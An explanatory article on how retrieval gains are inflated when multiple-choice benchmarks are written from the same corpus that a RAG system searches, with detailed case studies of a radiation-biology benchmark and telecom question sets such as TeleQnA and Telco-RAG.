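# Multiple-Choice Benchmarks Generated From a Retrieval Corpus and How to Detect Inflated Gains

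## What does a question written from the searched documents measure?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions from documents outside its training data. A search program finds passages in a document collection, called the corpus, and adds them to the model's prompt before the model answers.

To test whether such a system works, developers need questions with known answers. Hiring experts to write them is expensive, so many developers use a language model instead, often giving it the same corpus that the system will later search. Multiple choice is popular because a program can grade the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 31.2% contained items generated by a language model and 40.0% used multiple choice at least in part.

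Models tend to score higher on tests generated from a corpus when they can search it. This may be because search supplies knowledge the models lacked, because a question written from a passage is a very good search query for that passage, or both. If the second explanation holds, the gain would shrink on questions that weren't written from the corpus.

### From document to answer

A model's knowledge stops when its training ends. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, call RAG the default way to get around this limit, since general training doesn't cover a client's files or yesterday's news. Further training is often not a workable alternative, because it requires access to the model's weights, which many commercial providers do not give, and can damage abilities the model already had.

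Before anyone asks a question, software extracts clean text from web pages and PDFs and cuts it into chunks, short passages that are stored and retrieved as units. The simplest method is to use a fixed length with some overlap between neighbours, which is fast but, as Tang and colleagues point out, can split a thought between chunks. The software then builds a searchable index. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an index with two representations of the text. One is for word matching, typically with BM25, a formula that scores a passage by the words it shares with the query. The other is for dense retrieval, which compares numerical representations of meaning and so can match a paraphrase.

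When a question arrives, the system turns it into a query, ranks the chunks, and adds the best few to the prompt with the question. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim et al., 2026) treats this selection as the main decision in the procedure because it determines which parts of the corpus the model can use. In newer systems, the model acts as an agent and chooses whether to search, what to search for and how often, but it still depends on what the index contains.

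### One item, followed through

A multiple-choice item has a stem (the question itself), one correct option and several wrong options, called distractors. Blind guessing among *k* options gives an expected score of 1/*k*, which is 25% for four options and about 14% for the seven that *Automated MCQA Benchmarking at Scale* (Gokdemir, Getty and colleagues, 2025) used in a study of radiation and cancer biology. In *Automated Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Task-Specific Exam Generation*, Guinet, Omidvar-Tehrani and colleagues (2024) note that a model with a document in its prompt can produce a question and the right answer fairly easily, but that good distractors take considerably more effort.

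Suppose a paper on vegetable growing contains the sentence "Lettuce seedlings held at 12 °C for nine days before planting out lost 31% less leaf area to slugs than seedlings taken straight from the greenhouse." A language model receives the chunk containing that sentence (the source chunk) and an instruction to write a question that makes sense without the paper. The model writes, "By how much does holding lettuce seedlings at 12 °C for nine days before planting out reduce the leaf area lost to slugs?" The options are 9%, 18%, 31% and 46%.

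The system under test sends this stem to the index. Hardly any other chunk mentions lettuce, slugs, nine days and 12 °C together, so the source chunk ranks first. The prompt now includes a sentence with the figure 31%, and the model picks the one option of the four that matches it. Without search, the model would almost certainly not know a figure from one obscure experiment, and it would be right about one time in four.

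A horticulture exam written by someone who never saw the paper might include this question: "A grower loses much of each lettuce crop to slugs in the fortnight after planting out. Which change in how the seedlings are raised is most likely to help?" The correct option is a spell in a cold frame. The paper's sentence would be useful here too, if the search found it. But the stem shares few words with it, and every other chunk about slugs is also a candidate for the prompt. The model would also have to infer from an experiment at 12 °C that a cold frame would help. A correct answer to the generated question is therefore weak evidence about how the system would do on this one.

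### Closed-book accuracy and retrieval gain

Two quantities recur in all work on the subject. For a test of *N* questions:

Closed-book accuracy = (number correct with no retrieved text) / *N*

Retrieval gain = 100 × (accuracy with retrieval − closed-book accuracy), in percentage points

If a model gets 96 of 200 questions right without search and 164 with it, its closed-book accuracy is 48%, its accuracy with retrieval is 82%, and the retrieval gain is 34 points. Some authors would report the same change as a 71% improvement over the closed-book score, which sounds like a different result.

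Closed-book accuracy includes lucky guesses. If a model can answer a share *p* of the questions without guessing and picks at random among *k* options on the rest, its expected accuracy is *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*. When *p* is 40%, that is 55% with four options and about 49% with seven. Adding options therefore leaves more room for a gain, even when the model and the search stay the same.

Guinet and colleagues at Amazon's cloud division built exams of this kind from four corpora: troubleshooting guides, abstracts of research papers, questions from the StackExchange forums and company filings to the US securities regulator. They tested models closed-book, with retrieval, and with an oracle that supplies the document each question came from. Llama 2 70B, the largest of the now-old models they tried, averaged 49.3% closed-book, 71.8% with the retrieval method that did best on average and 74.8% with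 the oracle. Retrieval thus raised the score by 22.5 points, to 3 points below the oracle.

Search may not always have found the source document. On the research abstracts, several search methods beat the oracle, which Guinet and colleagues attribute to overlap within the corpus, since another chunk can be more helpful than the one the question was written from. Retrieval can also lower accuracy. On the troubleshooting guides, a poorly suited search method lowered the smaller Mistral 7B's accuracy from 52.2% to 45.5%, presumably by filling the prompt with irrelevant text.

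### Four claims that might rest on the score

Suppose a system shows a large retrieval gain on several thousand items like the one about lettuce. Its developers might use that result to claim any of the following:

1. The system finds facts in this corpus.
2. The model reads a passage correctly once it has the passage.
3. The system now answers questions in the field better than the model did alone.
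4. The system would pass a professional exam in the field.

Whether the score supports them is a question of validity. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, joint guidance from the American associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement (AERA, APA and NCME), defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. Under this definition, a test can be good evidence for one statement and poor evidence for another, so a claim that it is valid must specify the interpretation and use.

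Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this idea to machine learning and formalize it as M(F) ∧ A → I. The measured scores M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, imply an inference I. A bigger inference requires more assumptions, and each assumption requires its own evidence.

The claim that the system can find facts in the corpus depends on the fewest conditions. The items should be a fair sample of what the corpus contains, there should be enough of them, and the model should not have known the answers already. The lettuce item is a reasonable test of this claim, since the system had to pick one chunk out of perhaps a hundred thousand.

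Reading is harder to measure because the overall score also depends on searching, so a wrong answer may come from a bad search or from misreading a good passage. The oracle condition helps by removing the search. Even then, the answer to the lettuce item is a number that appears in the passage next to the words of the stem, and a model can find it by matching those words without understanding much about seedlings or slugs.

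Freiesleben and Zezulka would call the claim about the field an extrapolation, which requires performance to hold up across related problems and other sources of data. Ten thousand more questions from the same chunks would reduce the statistical error on the first claim but would not support the claim about the field, because they too would be written from the searched documents.

Passing an exam also requires that the corpus cover the syllabus, that the exam's style of question suit the system, and that the absolute score clear a pass mark. Absolute scores don't reliably carry over from one test to another. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. The models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, although their order stayed the same. An exam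 written by human specialists differs from a quiz generated from a corpus far more than those two sets of images differed from each other.

Developers often leave this reasoning out. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its developers claimed.

### When a shared source is no defect

Still, the purpose of retrieval is to find the answer in the index. If a company buys a RAG system to help its engineers search 1,249 troubleshooting pages, then questions from those pages are the right test, and a system that finds the page behind each question is doing its job. Guinet and colleagues explicitly define their task as answering questions with the support of a corpus in which one expects to find the answer, and they make no claim about exams written by anyone else.

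The same point has long been accepted in school testing. According to AERA, APA and NCME, a test used to decide whether a pupil moves up a year may properly cover only what the school taught. A test used to compare achievement between states may also cover material that some schools neglected. Limiting a test to taught material is a fault only if someone interprets the result as the broader comparison.

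The reply succeeds, I think most testers would agree, for the claim about finding facts in the corpus.

But that claim usually has an unstated condition about who is asking and in what words. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, tested the claim on a chatbot for students at the Warsaw University of Technology. They had a language model write 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, and collected 322 questions from students. For the generated questions, the right source was among the top five search results 82% to 90% of the time, depending on the search method. About half of the student questions had a fixed source page, and for those the figure was 53% to 55%. A program that returned the same five popular pages for every question would have scored 54.5%.

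The shared source accounts for only part of that difference. The students' questions averaged 6.8 words and the language model's averaged 15.7, and people filling in a survey may write shorter questions than people who want an answer. Kucia and Gawlik say that their results are "not an argument against synthetic evaluation". They recommend using generated questions to check that the system can reach all parts of its corpus, and object only when developers treat the score as a forecast of real use.

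### Source leakage, training contamination and memory

Source leakage is the part of a retrieval gain that exists only because someone wrote the question from text in the index. It is a problem for claims about the field and the exam, where developers want to know how much search would help with questions from other sources.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Valyu, a commercial research agent that can search PubMed, the index of biomedical literature. They found no leaked material in what it retrieved for 100 medical licensing questions. They also tested it on 100 questions from PubMedQA, a benchmark whose questions come from PubMed abstracts and so overlap with the documents Valyu can search. There they found leaked material in 65 cases according to their appendix and in 78% according to their main text. The agent and its search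 engine were the same in both tests, and the origin of the questions made the difference.

However, Wang and colleagues found no reliable benefit when an agent retrieves the wording or source passage of a question without its answer, which they call "question-context leakage." On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, the agent Tongyi Deep Research correctly answered about 62% of the 115 questions in this group, compared with 87% of the whole set. The comparison is rough because harder questions may lead to longer searches, and because the detector looks for shared wording and so also catches pages that only reprint a question. Accuracy did rise sharply with the retrieval of a published answer key, which Wang and colleagues treat as a separate and more serious problem.

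Training contamination happens earlier. Suppose the makers of the lettuce item post it online with its answer, and a company trains its next model on that page. The model can then choose 31% without searching. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, use the term "benchmark aging" for the gradual version of this, in which more of a test ends up in the models the longer it circulates.

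Other questions need no retrieval because the answer is common knowledge. A model trained on a wide range of text can name the capital of Australia without having seen the test question. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 questions from benchmarks for retrieval systems and withheld all documents. It still answered 50% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, whose questions are supposed to require facts from several documents, and 75% on QASC, a set of science questions. They call this "knowledge leakage", although nothing has leaked from an index. A high closed-book score alone is not enough to tell whether the model saw the test or just knows the subject.

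The distinction matters because these problems affect retrieval gain differently. Source leakage inflates the gain by raising accuracy with retrieval. Training contamination and ordinary knowledge raise closed-book accuracy, which leaves less for search to add and usually makes the gain smaller. Removing every question the model can answer unaided deals only with the problems that raise closed-book accuracy. The remaining questions will tend to be about particulars, such as the 31% in the slug experiment, which a model can hardly get right without finding the passage they came from.

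## What happened when the same systems took generated questions and a real exam?

Gokdemir and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago generated 16,680 questions from research literature on radiation and cancer biology. They tested eight small language models on these questions and on 335 that specialists had written for doctors training in radiation oncology, using the same search indexes for both sets.

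On average, retrieval raised scores about twice as much on the generated questions as on the specialists' questions. The results for individual models are less consistent, and part of the data suggests that some of the retrieved text is useful well beyond the questions it came from.

### The pipeline

The group collected 14,115 full papers and 8,433 abstracts by searching Semantic Scholar, a database of research literature, for keywords on cancer and radiation biology. Software extracted the text and divided it into 173,318 chunks. It used PubMedBERT, a small model trained on biomedical text, to represent the meaning of each run of sentences as numbers, and started a new chunk wherever the meaning changed sharply rather than at a fixed length.

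GPT-4.1, then one of OpenAI's leading models, wrote one question per chunk. *Toward a Computable Scientific Corpus* (Gökdemir, 2026), the lead author's later dissertation, describes the prompts. GPT-4.1 first summarized the chunk in a sentence or two and expanded on its central idea. It then wrote a question with one correct answer and six distractors. The question had to refer to a concept that the chunk mentions directly, but it could not use phrases like "according to the passage", so that someone could answer it without seeing the chunk.

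GPT-4.1 also graded each question from 1 to 10 on clarity, correctness, plausibility of the distractors and educational value. The group discarded questions with a composite score below 7 and kept only 9.6%. A filter like this may remove confusing or trivial questions, but a question full of specific detail could score well on all four criteria, so the filter doesn't detect questions that are unusually good search queries for their own chunks.

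The first search index contained all 173,318 chunks, including those used to generate the surviving questions. For each test question, the system retrieved the five chunks closest to it in meaning and added them to the prompt.

The second kind of index held reasoning traces. The group had GPT-4.1 work through all 16,680 questions and stored its reasoning in three styles, each with its own index. A detailed trace covers every option, a focused trace gives the main principle and then rules out the wrong options, and an efficient trace is a brief rationale. The group instructed GPT-4.1 to leave out the final answer so that the small model could not simply copy it. For the question about lettuce seedlings, a focused trace might include the principle that cold toughens leaves and reasons against 9%, 18% and 46%, which would leave little doubt about the answer.

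The right record was probably also easier to find in the trace indexes, because each had about a tenth as many entries as the chunk index, and one of those entries was about the exact question the model was answering.

### The exam

The independent questions come from a study guide that the American Society for Radiation Oncology (ASTRO, 2023) produced for radiation oncologists in training. They are practice questions, not a past exam paper, but the guide's editors aligned it with the American Board of Radiology's guide to the written exam. Its 32 topics range from the physics of radiation to cancer immunology. One question asks for the approximate lifetime of a hydroxyl radical (about a billionth of a second), with options from 10⁻¹⁵ seconds to a minute. Most questions have five options instead of seven, so blind guessing would score about 20%.

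The guide has 337 questions, and the group left out two that require an image. It also had GPT-5 pick out the 189 questions that need no mathematical reasoning, because the group didn't expect such small models to calculate well.

Gökdemir describes the exam as independent of the question generator and the corpus, which is broadly right because specialists wrote the questions without using the group's index. However, the answer sections cite journal articles, some of which could be among the corpus's 22,548 documents. ASTRO also publishes the guide, with answers and explanations, on its website. A model trained on the guide would do better without retrieval, and GPT-4.1 could have repeated some of the guide's explanations in the traces.

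### The scores

The eight models date from 2024 and 2025, have between 1.1 and 14 billion parameters, and are all far weaker than current leading models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Best traces" is each model's highest score among the three styles of trace.

| Model | Generated, no retrieval | Generated, chunks | Generated, best traces | Exam, no retrieval | Exam, chunks | Exam, best traces |
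|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 38.0 | 44.3 | 73.6 | 44.6 | 26.9 | 56.3 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 17.6 | 43.4 | 71.0 | 8.9 | 26.3 | 31.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 74.5 | 83.7 | 87.8 | 48.4 | 55.1 | 60.5 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 47.1 | 80.3 | 85.6 | 37.7 | 70.6 | 77.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.7 | 83.9 | 88.9 | 49.4 | 54.2 | 57.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 83.0 | 86.4 | 89.7 | 66.5 | 67.4 | 54.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.9 | 90.0 | 91.6 | 64.4 | 70.4 | 68.6 |
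| Qwen-1.5-14B | 77.6 | 85.3 | 91.4 | 56.0 | 58.7 | 60.2 |
| Mean | 61.7 | 74.7 | 85.0 | 47.0 | 53.7 | 58.3 |
| Mean retrieval gain, in points | – | 13.0 | 23.3 | – | 6.7 | 11.3 |

The mean gain from chunks fell from 13.0 points on the generated questions to 6.7 on the exam, and the mean gain from traces fell from 23.3 to 11.3. All eight models gained less from chunks on the exam than on the generated questions, and seven gained less from traces. The exception was SmolLM3, whose trace gain was a point higher on the exam.

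The generated questions were easier than the exam. Without retrieval, the models averaged 61.7% on the generated questions and 47.0% on the exam, even though the generated questions had more wrong options. Retrieval still raised scores more on the generated questions, where there was less room to improve.

Picking each model's best style of trace after seeing the results favors traces over chunks. This makes little difference on the generated questions, where the detailed, focused and efficient styles have mean gains of 22.0, 22.8 and 21.3 points. It could matter more on the exam, which has far fewer questions and for which the published tables give only the best style.

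### Models that don't fit the pattern

SmolLM3 gained 33.2 points from chunks on the generated questions and 32.9 on the exam. Without SmolLM3, the mean gain from chunks would be 10.1 points on the generated questions and 3.0 on the exam.

Such similar jumps on such different tests would be odd if the information in the chunks caused them. SmolLM3 started far behind Gemma 3 4B, a model of about the same size and age. With chunks, it nearly caught up on the generated questions and scored 15 points higher on the exam. Without retrieval, it may often have failed to give a usable answer, and extra text in the prompt may have fixed that for reasons unrelated to radiation biology. A run with irrelevant text in the prompt would have tested this.

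TinyLlama probably had a similar problem. Its 8.9% on the exam is less than half of what blind guessing would give, which suggests that many of its answers weren't valid choices. Chunks raised its score to 26.3%, only slightly above guessing. The table lists this as a gain of 17.4 points, but it isn't good evidence that the model learned much from the papers.

By contrast, chunks raised OLMo-7B's score on the generated questions from 38.0% to 44.3% but lowered its exam score from 44.6% to 26.9%. One possible reason is that the prompt was too long. OLMo and TinyLlama can process only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. The full papers produced only about 12 chunks each, so five chunks could easily fill or exceed that limit. With chunks, the two models had almost the same exam score, which fits this explanation. OLMo's improvement on the generated questions would also fit if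 the source chunk usually ranked first and so stayed in the prompt when others were cut off, but the published results give no way to check.

The five models other than SmolLM3, TinyLlama and OLMo gained an average of 7.7 points from chunks on the generated questions and 4.2 on the exam. That gap is smaller than in the averages for all eight models, but each of the five still gained more on the generated questions.

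Traces caused the other large drop. Llama-3-8B fell from 66.5% on the exam without retrieval to 54.2% with its best style of trace. On the 189 non-mathematical questions, however, traces raised its score from 75.7% to 80.4%, so the whole loss must come from the other 146. The published percentages imply that it answered about 80 of those correctly without retrieval and perhaps as few as 30 with traces. (The second figure is a minimum, because a different style may have been best on each set.)

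Gökdemir says traces have a weaker effect on mathematical questions because they can't replace the ability to calculate. But a model that is bad at arithmetic should do about as badly with traces as without them. A fall this large suggests that the traces made the model's answers worse, perhaps because it copied steps or numbers from a calculation for a different question.

### The questions without mathematics

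On the non-mathematical part of the exam, chunks and traces move in opposite directions.

| Questions | Mean gain from chunks | Mean gain from best traces |
|---|---|---|
| Generated (16,680) | 13.0 | 23.3 |
| Exam, all (335) | 6.7 | 11.3 |
| Exam, non-mathematical (189) | 3.5 | 18.0 |

Retrieved chunks did not raise several models' scores here. Qwen stayed at 66.7%, Llama-3-8B fell from 75.7% to 73.0%, and OLMo fell by about half, from 47.1% to 23.8%.

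These figures are hard to reconcile with the dissertation's explanation for why retrieval helped less on the exam. Gökdemir says a smaller gain is to be expected because the exam includes calculations, diagrams and clinical judgment. But the group had already removed the two questions that needed an image, and excluding the mathematical questions makes the chunk gain smaller. The published scores imply a mean chunk gain of about 10.8 points on the 146 mathematical questions, three times the gain on the rest. Clinical judgment could still be part of the reason.

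The coverage of the corpus could also explain the difference between the results on the generated questions and the exam. A research paper on radiation damage may never mention how long a hydroxyl radical lasts, because its readers already know. If the index lacks the textbook facts that the exam tests, retrieved chunks would help little on the exam even if source leakage played no part in the gains on the generated questions.

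On the non-mathematical questions, all eight models did better with their best traces than with chunks or without retrieval. Gemma 3 4B's score rose from 54.0% to 80.4%, a gain of 26.4 points, compared with 13.3 points on the generated questions.

This is the study's best evidence that leakage doesn't explain all of the gains. GPT-4.1 wrote traces only for generated questions, so no exam question had its own trace in the index. A trace written for the generated question about nine days at 12 °C, explaining that cold toughens seedlings, could also help with the exam question about cold frames. At least some of the help from traces carries over to new questions.

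Subtracting the gain on the exam from the gain on the generated questions is not a very reliable way to estimate source leakage. It assumes that the genuine benefit of retrieval is the same on both tests, so any additional gain on the generated questions is leakage. Using the full exam, this gives 6.3 points of leakage for chunks and 12.0 for traces. Using only the non-mathematical questions, it gives about 9.5 for chunks and 5.3 for traces, which reverses the order of the two sources.

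Gökdemir suggests three reasons why traces help more than chunks. They contain less irrelevant material, they set out reasoning that a small model would otherwise have to do itself, and they draw on all of GPT-4.1's knowledge. To support the first reason, Gökdemir notes that the traces take up about 50 MB, while the numerical representations of the chunks take up 747 MB, about 15 times as much. But most of that difference is because there were ten times as many chunks as questions.

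The third reason, that GPT-4.1 may have supplied textbook knowledge the papers leave out, affects how to interpret the exam result. A hospital that wanted a better small model wouldn't mind where the knowledge came from. But someone deciding whether to build an index of research papers would learn little about the papers' value from a gain that came from GPT-4.1's own knowledge.

### Similar results from other groups

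Two other groups have tested whether text about one set of problems helps with another, using checks that the Argonne study lacks.

In *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models*, Alkiek, Jurgens and Vydiswaran (2025) grouped the training questions from MedQA, a collection of medical board exam questions, into clusters of about three. They had GPT-5 write an instruction for each cluster, with background facts, a procedure and common mistakes. Five small models then answered 1,273 separate test questions with the five most relevant instructions in the prompt. Their mean accuracy rose 10.6 points, from 64.3% to 74.9%. Using passages from medical textbooks instead raised it by only 3.9 points.

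Instructions chosen at random lowered the mean score by 2.0 points, so the models needed relevant text, not just more text. A run like this could have explained SmolLM3's jump.

Alkiek and colleagues also checked whether the instructions contained test questions and found no shared sequence of 13 words. They then gave the models the answer options and the retrieved text without the question. The models chose the correct option 38.4% of the time with instructions, 39.8% with textbook passages and 22.7% with the options alone, so the instructions revealed no more about the answers than ordinary textbook passages did. But the training and test questions come from the same collection of board exam questions, so they are probably more alike than the Argonne group's generated questions and the ASTRO guide.

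Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, tested a method closer to Argonne's with larger models. They built an index of traces from tens of thousands of other problems, mostly in mathematics, and removed those that closely matched a test question, about 1.8% of the data. Their tests included the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, whose problems were published after the collections used to build the index.

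Retrieving unedited traces from an older Gemini model raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on these problems from 53.3% to 80.0% and GPT-5's from 86.7% to 91.7%. The two editions have 60 problems in total, so GPT-5's gain is three more correct answers. Retrieving mathematical web pages instead lowered the scores of all three models tested.

Traces can therefore help with mathematics, at least when the model is strong enough and the traces come from suitable problems. Llama-3-8B's collapse on the mathematical exam questions may be due more to that model, or to traces about cancer papers, than to traces in general. Both studies make it more plausible that the Argonne traces taught the small models something more widely useful. Neither shows how much of the 23.3-point gain on the generated questions came from such learning, because every generated question also had its own trace in the Argonne index.

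### The paper's wording and its tables

In their introduction, Gokdemir and colleagues write that on the exam, retrieving traces "achieves the best accuracy across all models." Their table shows this for six of the eight models. Both Llama models did best with chunks, and Llama-3-8B did worst with traces out of the three conditions. In the results section, they write more carefully that traces usually do better than chunks, but in the conclusion they again claim that traces "consistently outperform" both alternatives.

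Some of the percentages in the text don't match the table either. According to the text, retrieval improved SmolLM3's score on the full exam by about 20% relative to its score without retrieval, but the table shows a rise from 37.7% to 77.2%, which is a relative improvement of about 105%.

The dissertation gives GPT-4's score on the exam as 271 out of 335, or 80.9%. The best small model on the same 335 questions was SmolLM3, with 77.2%. Yet in the abstract for their talk at a workshop of SC25, a supercomputing conference in November 2025, Gokdemir and colleagues say that traces enable several small models to surpass GPT-4 on the exam.

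Three models scored higher on the 189 non-mathematical questions than GPT-4's 80.9% on the whole exam: SmolLM3 with 89.4%, Llama-3.1-8B with 85.7% and Qwen with 82.5%. But the non-mathematical questions are easier than the exam as a whole. Without retrieval, the eight small models averaged 55.0% on them and 47.0% on the whole exam. A fair comparison would need GPT-4's score on the same 189 questions. Gökdemir also lists Gemma 3 4B and Llama-3-8B among the models that "reach or surpass" GPT-4, although both scored 80.4%.

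### What the design leaves open

The group tested each model without retrieval, with chunks and with traces. It never retested a question after removing its source chunk or its own trace from the index. The published results also don't show how often the search returned either one.

Without those runs, it is unclear whether the 13.0-point gain from chunks depends almost entirely on finding the source chunk, or whether the models would do nearly as well without it because other papers in the index contain the same knowledge. The same uncertainty applies to the 23.3-point gain from traces, where leakage is a more obvious worry because the index holds GPT-4.1's reasoning about the exact question.

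The exam can't replace these runs because it differs from the generated questions in too many ways. It has fewer options per question, more calculation, and a syllabus that the corpus may not cover. Each difference could change the retrieval gain even if no question had a source chunk in the index.

The dissertation, which appeared nine months after the paper, reports the same scores and adds no new runs. Gökdemir notes that the generated questions and the search index come from the same literature, but doesn't list this as a limitation. The listed limitations do include the reliance on GPT-4.1 as the only source of traces. Gökdemir also argues that generating new questions on demand eliminates contamination "by design." That may be true of training contamination, but new questions don't reduce source leakage.

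The group is now working on a much larger version, ExaForge, which aims to produce 100 million traces from 10 million papers. The missing chunk test could be run on the existing benchmark without new questions or experts. Each question's record already includes its source chunk's identifier, so the search program would only have to skip that chunk when searching for that question.

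## In what ways can question writing and retrieval share material?

Leaving the source chunk in the index is the most obvious way for a test to favor retrieval, but removing that chunk may not be enough. Questions and index can also share material when developers filter the questions, tune the search, add new text to the index or give one model several jobs. Each practice leaves evidence in a paper or its data files that shows where source leakage could have occurred, though it doesn't prove that a gain is inflated.

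Many of the best-documented examples concern mobile networks. The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) publishes the technical standards for these networks in numbered releases, and several groups have built RAG systems to help engineers search the standards. The tests for these systems consist mostly of questions that a language model wrote from telecom documents.

### Questions that fit inside one chunk

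Developers often split their documents into chunks once, then use the same chunks to write questions and to build the search index. Everything needed to answer a question is then in a single index entry.

Suppose the lettuce paper describes the treatment at 12 °C at the end of one chunk and reports the 31% reduction at the start of the next. A model given only the second chunk can't generate a question about which temperature produced the reduction. A grower could ask that, and the search would have to find both chunks. Because the test has no such questions, splitting the paper in a bad place doesn't lower the system's score.

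The Argonne group wrote its questions this way, one per indexed chunk. *MM-Telco* (Kumar, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) selected even more strongly for self-contained passages. It divided 3GPP specifications into their numbered clauses and used a language model to discard any clause with too little information or too many references to other clauses. This makes it easier to write answerable questions, but engineers also need the clauses that depend on others. *MM-Telco* partly made up for this with 2,000 further questions that connect clauses from different documents.

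Single-passage questions can also hide differences between systems. For *ResearchQA*, Imran and Solanky (2026) generated 6,211 questions about 494 research papers and tested eight models on 100 of them. On questions answerable from one passage, every model averaged at least 4.8 out of 5 for factual accuracy. On questions that required several sections of a paper, the models cited between 54% and 96% of the required sections. The sample is small, but a test made only of single-passage questions would have missed most of that spread.

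A reader can check for this kind of overlap by comparing the source identifiers in the question file with the entries in the index, though not every benchmark makes this possible. *Tele-LLMs* (2024) describes Tele-Eval, a set of 750,000 generated telecom questions with answers. Each question includes the identifier of its source document, so anyone can remove that document from the index and run the question again.

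### Filters that keep the easy searches

Language models write many bad questions, so developers filter them. One common filter is a round trip, in which the developer searches the corpus with each new question and keeps the question only if the search finds its source passage. ARES, a 2023 framework for evaluating RAG systems, filters its synthetic questions this way.

The round-trip filter usefully removes questions like "What did the study find?", which could refer to thousands of passages. But it would also remove a clear question that uses different words from its source, like the one about cold frames, so the remaining questions are those that suit the search program.

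The effect on retrieval gain can be large. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly when the source chunk is in the prompt and 50% otherwise, including closed-book. If the search finds the source chunk for 700 of 1,000 questions, then:

Accuracy with retrieval = 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%

The retrieval gain is 28 points. If the developer keeps only the 700 questions that passed the round trip, accuracy with the same search rises to 90% and the gain to 40 points, although neither the search nor the model has improved. (This assumes that closed-book accuracy is the same on the questions that remain.)

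A filter can have a similar effect without any searching. Maatouk, Ayed and colleagues (2023) created *TeleQnA*, a set of 10,000 multiple-choice questions that became the standard telecom test. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a segment of a technical standard or research article and told it to write self-contained questions. A second copy of GPT-3.5 then answered each question with the same segment but without the marked answer. They kept the question only if the second copy chose the marked answer.

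Keeping only questions that GPT-3.5 answered correctly when given the source text removes many that have wrong or ambiguous answers. Without that text, GPT-3.5 later scored about 67% on a sample of 1,000 of the remaining questions. A RAG system that used GPT-3.5 and found the right segments could therefore gain up to about 33 points.

A telecom expert also reviewed each question with its source segment, and a second round of review removed near-duplicates. Maatouk and colleagues told reviewers to reject questions of only local interest, such as the results of one experiment, so the lettuce question would probably have been rejected. A later overview, *Large-Scale AI in Telecom* (2025), describes the human role as checking grammar and removing duplicated or degenerate questions, but according to the original paper, the experts also checked that the answers were correct.

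Signs of this problem include a small share of questions kept after filtering, a filter that uses the same search program or model as the test, and a search that finds the source almost every time. Releasing the rejected questions would let others measure the effect.

### Tuning on questions made by the same recipe

A RAG system has many settings, such as chunk length and the number of chunks it retrieves. Developers usually choose them by trying several values on practice questions. If a language model wrote the practice and test questions in the same way, the chosen settings may suit that style of question better than they suit the questions people ask.

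In *Telco-RAG*, Bornea, Ayed and colleagues (2024) built a system for 3GPP standards and tested it on the 1,840 TeleQnA questions about 3GPP documents. Four of the five authors had also worked on TeleQnA. To choose the system's settings, the team generated another 2,000 multiple-choice questions from 3GPP's Release 18, following the TeleQnA method.

They also trained a router, a small neural network that predicts which of 3GPP's 18 series of specifications a question is about, so the system can search only the most likely ones. They trained it on 30,000 synthetic questions from 500 Release 18 documents, with each question labeled with the series it came from.

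Bornea and colleagues say that synthetic data reduces the risk of overfitting to the test set, which is true in that the system can't memorize test questions it hasn't seen. But the synthetic questions may still share the test's typical length, vocabulary and reliance on a single segment, and some may be near-duplicates of test questions. Bornea and colleagues describe no check for that.

For example, chunks of 125 tokens gave 2.9% higher accuracy on average on the practice questions than chunks of 500 tokens, with the same total amount of retrieved text. This could be because standards are dense and short chunks contain less irrelevant material. It could also be because GPT-3.5 tends to base a question on one or two sentences, in which case longer chunks might be better for engineers' questions. The results on the practice questions don't show which explanation is correct.

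The choice probably had only a small effect on the score, though. In *Telco-oRAG*, a later version with the same practice and router data, Bornea, Ayed and colleagues (2025) chose 250-token chunks. Their best result was 79.6% with that size and 78.8% with 500-token chunks, a difference of 16 questions out of 2,000.

The router's results are harder to interpret because it was trained on 30,000 questions from the same release as the practice questions, while GPT-4 was given only descriptions of the series. The router's first choice of series was correct for 51.3% of the practice questions, compared with 30.4% for GPT-4. With five choices each, the figures were 88.3% and 85.6%. Some of the router's advantage may come from training on how generated questions refer to their topics.

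On the test, Bornea and colleagues report an average improvement of 14.45% over GPT-3.5 without retrieval and 6.6% over GPT-3.5 with plain RAG. Any benefit from tuning to the style of the questions would mostly be in the 6.6%, because the plain RAG system could search too. That figure also includes more ordinary improvements, such as a glossary of 3GPP terms. The team sensibly left the answer options out of the search query, since an engineer wouldn't have any to type in.

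A competing system did well without fine-tuning on telecom questions. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Chat3GPP*, indexed Releases 17 and 18 and tested on TeleQnA questions about those releases:

| System | Release 17 questions | Release 18 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Tele-it (fine-tuned, no retrieval) | 53.1% | 57.1% |
| Telco-RAG | 72.5% | 78.4% |
| Chat3GPP | 78.3% | 79.1% |

A system can therefore score high on this test without being tuned on similar questions. A match between the index and the test may matter more. In their own experiments, Bornea and colleagues indexed only Release 18, and they acknowledge that this made Telco-RAG and its successor "particularly effective" on the 3GPP questions. Telco-RAG's lower score on Release 17 is consistent with this explanation. But the fine-tuned model, which used no retrieval, also scored 4 points lower on Release 17, so those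 questions may be harder.

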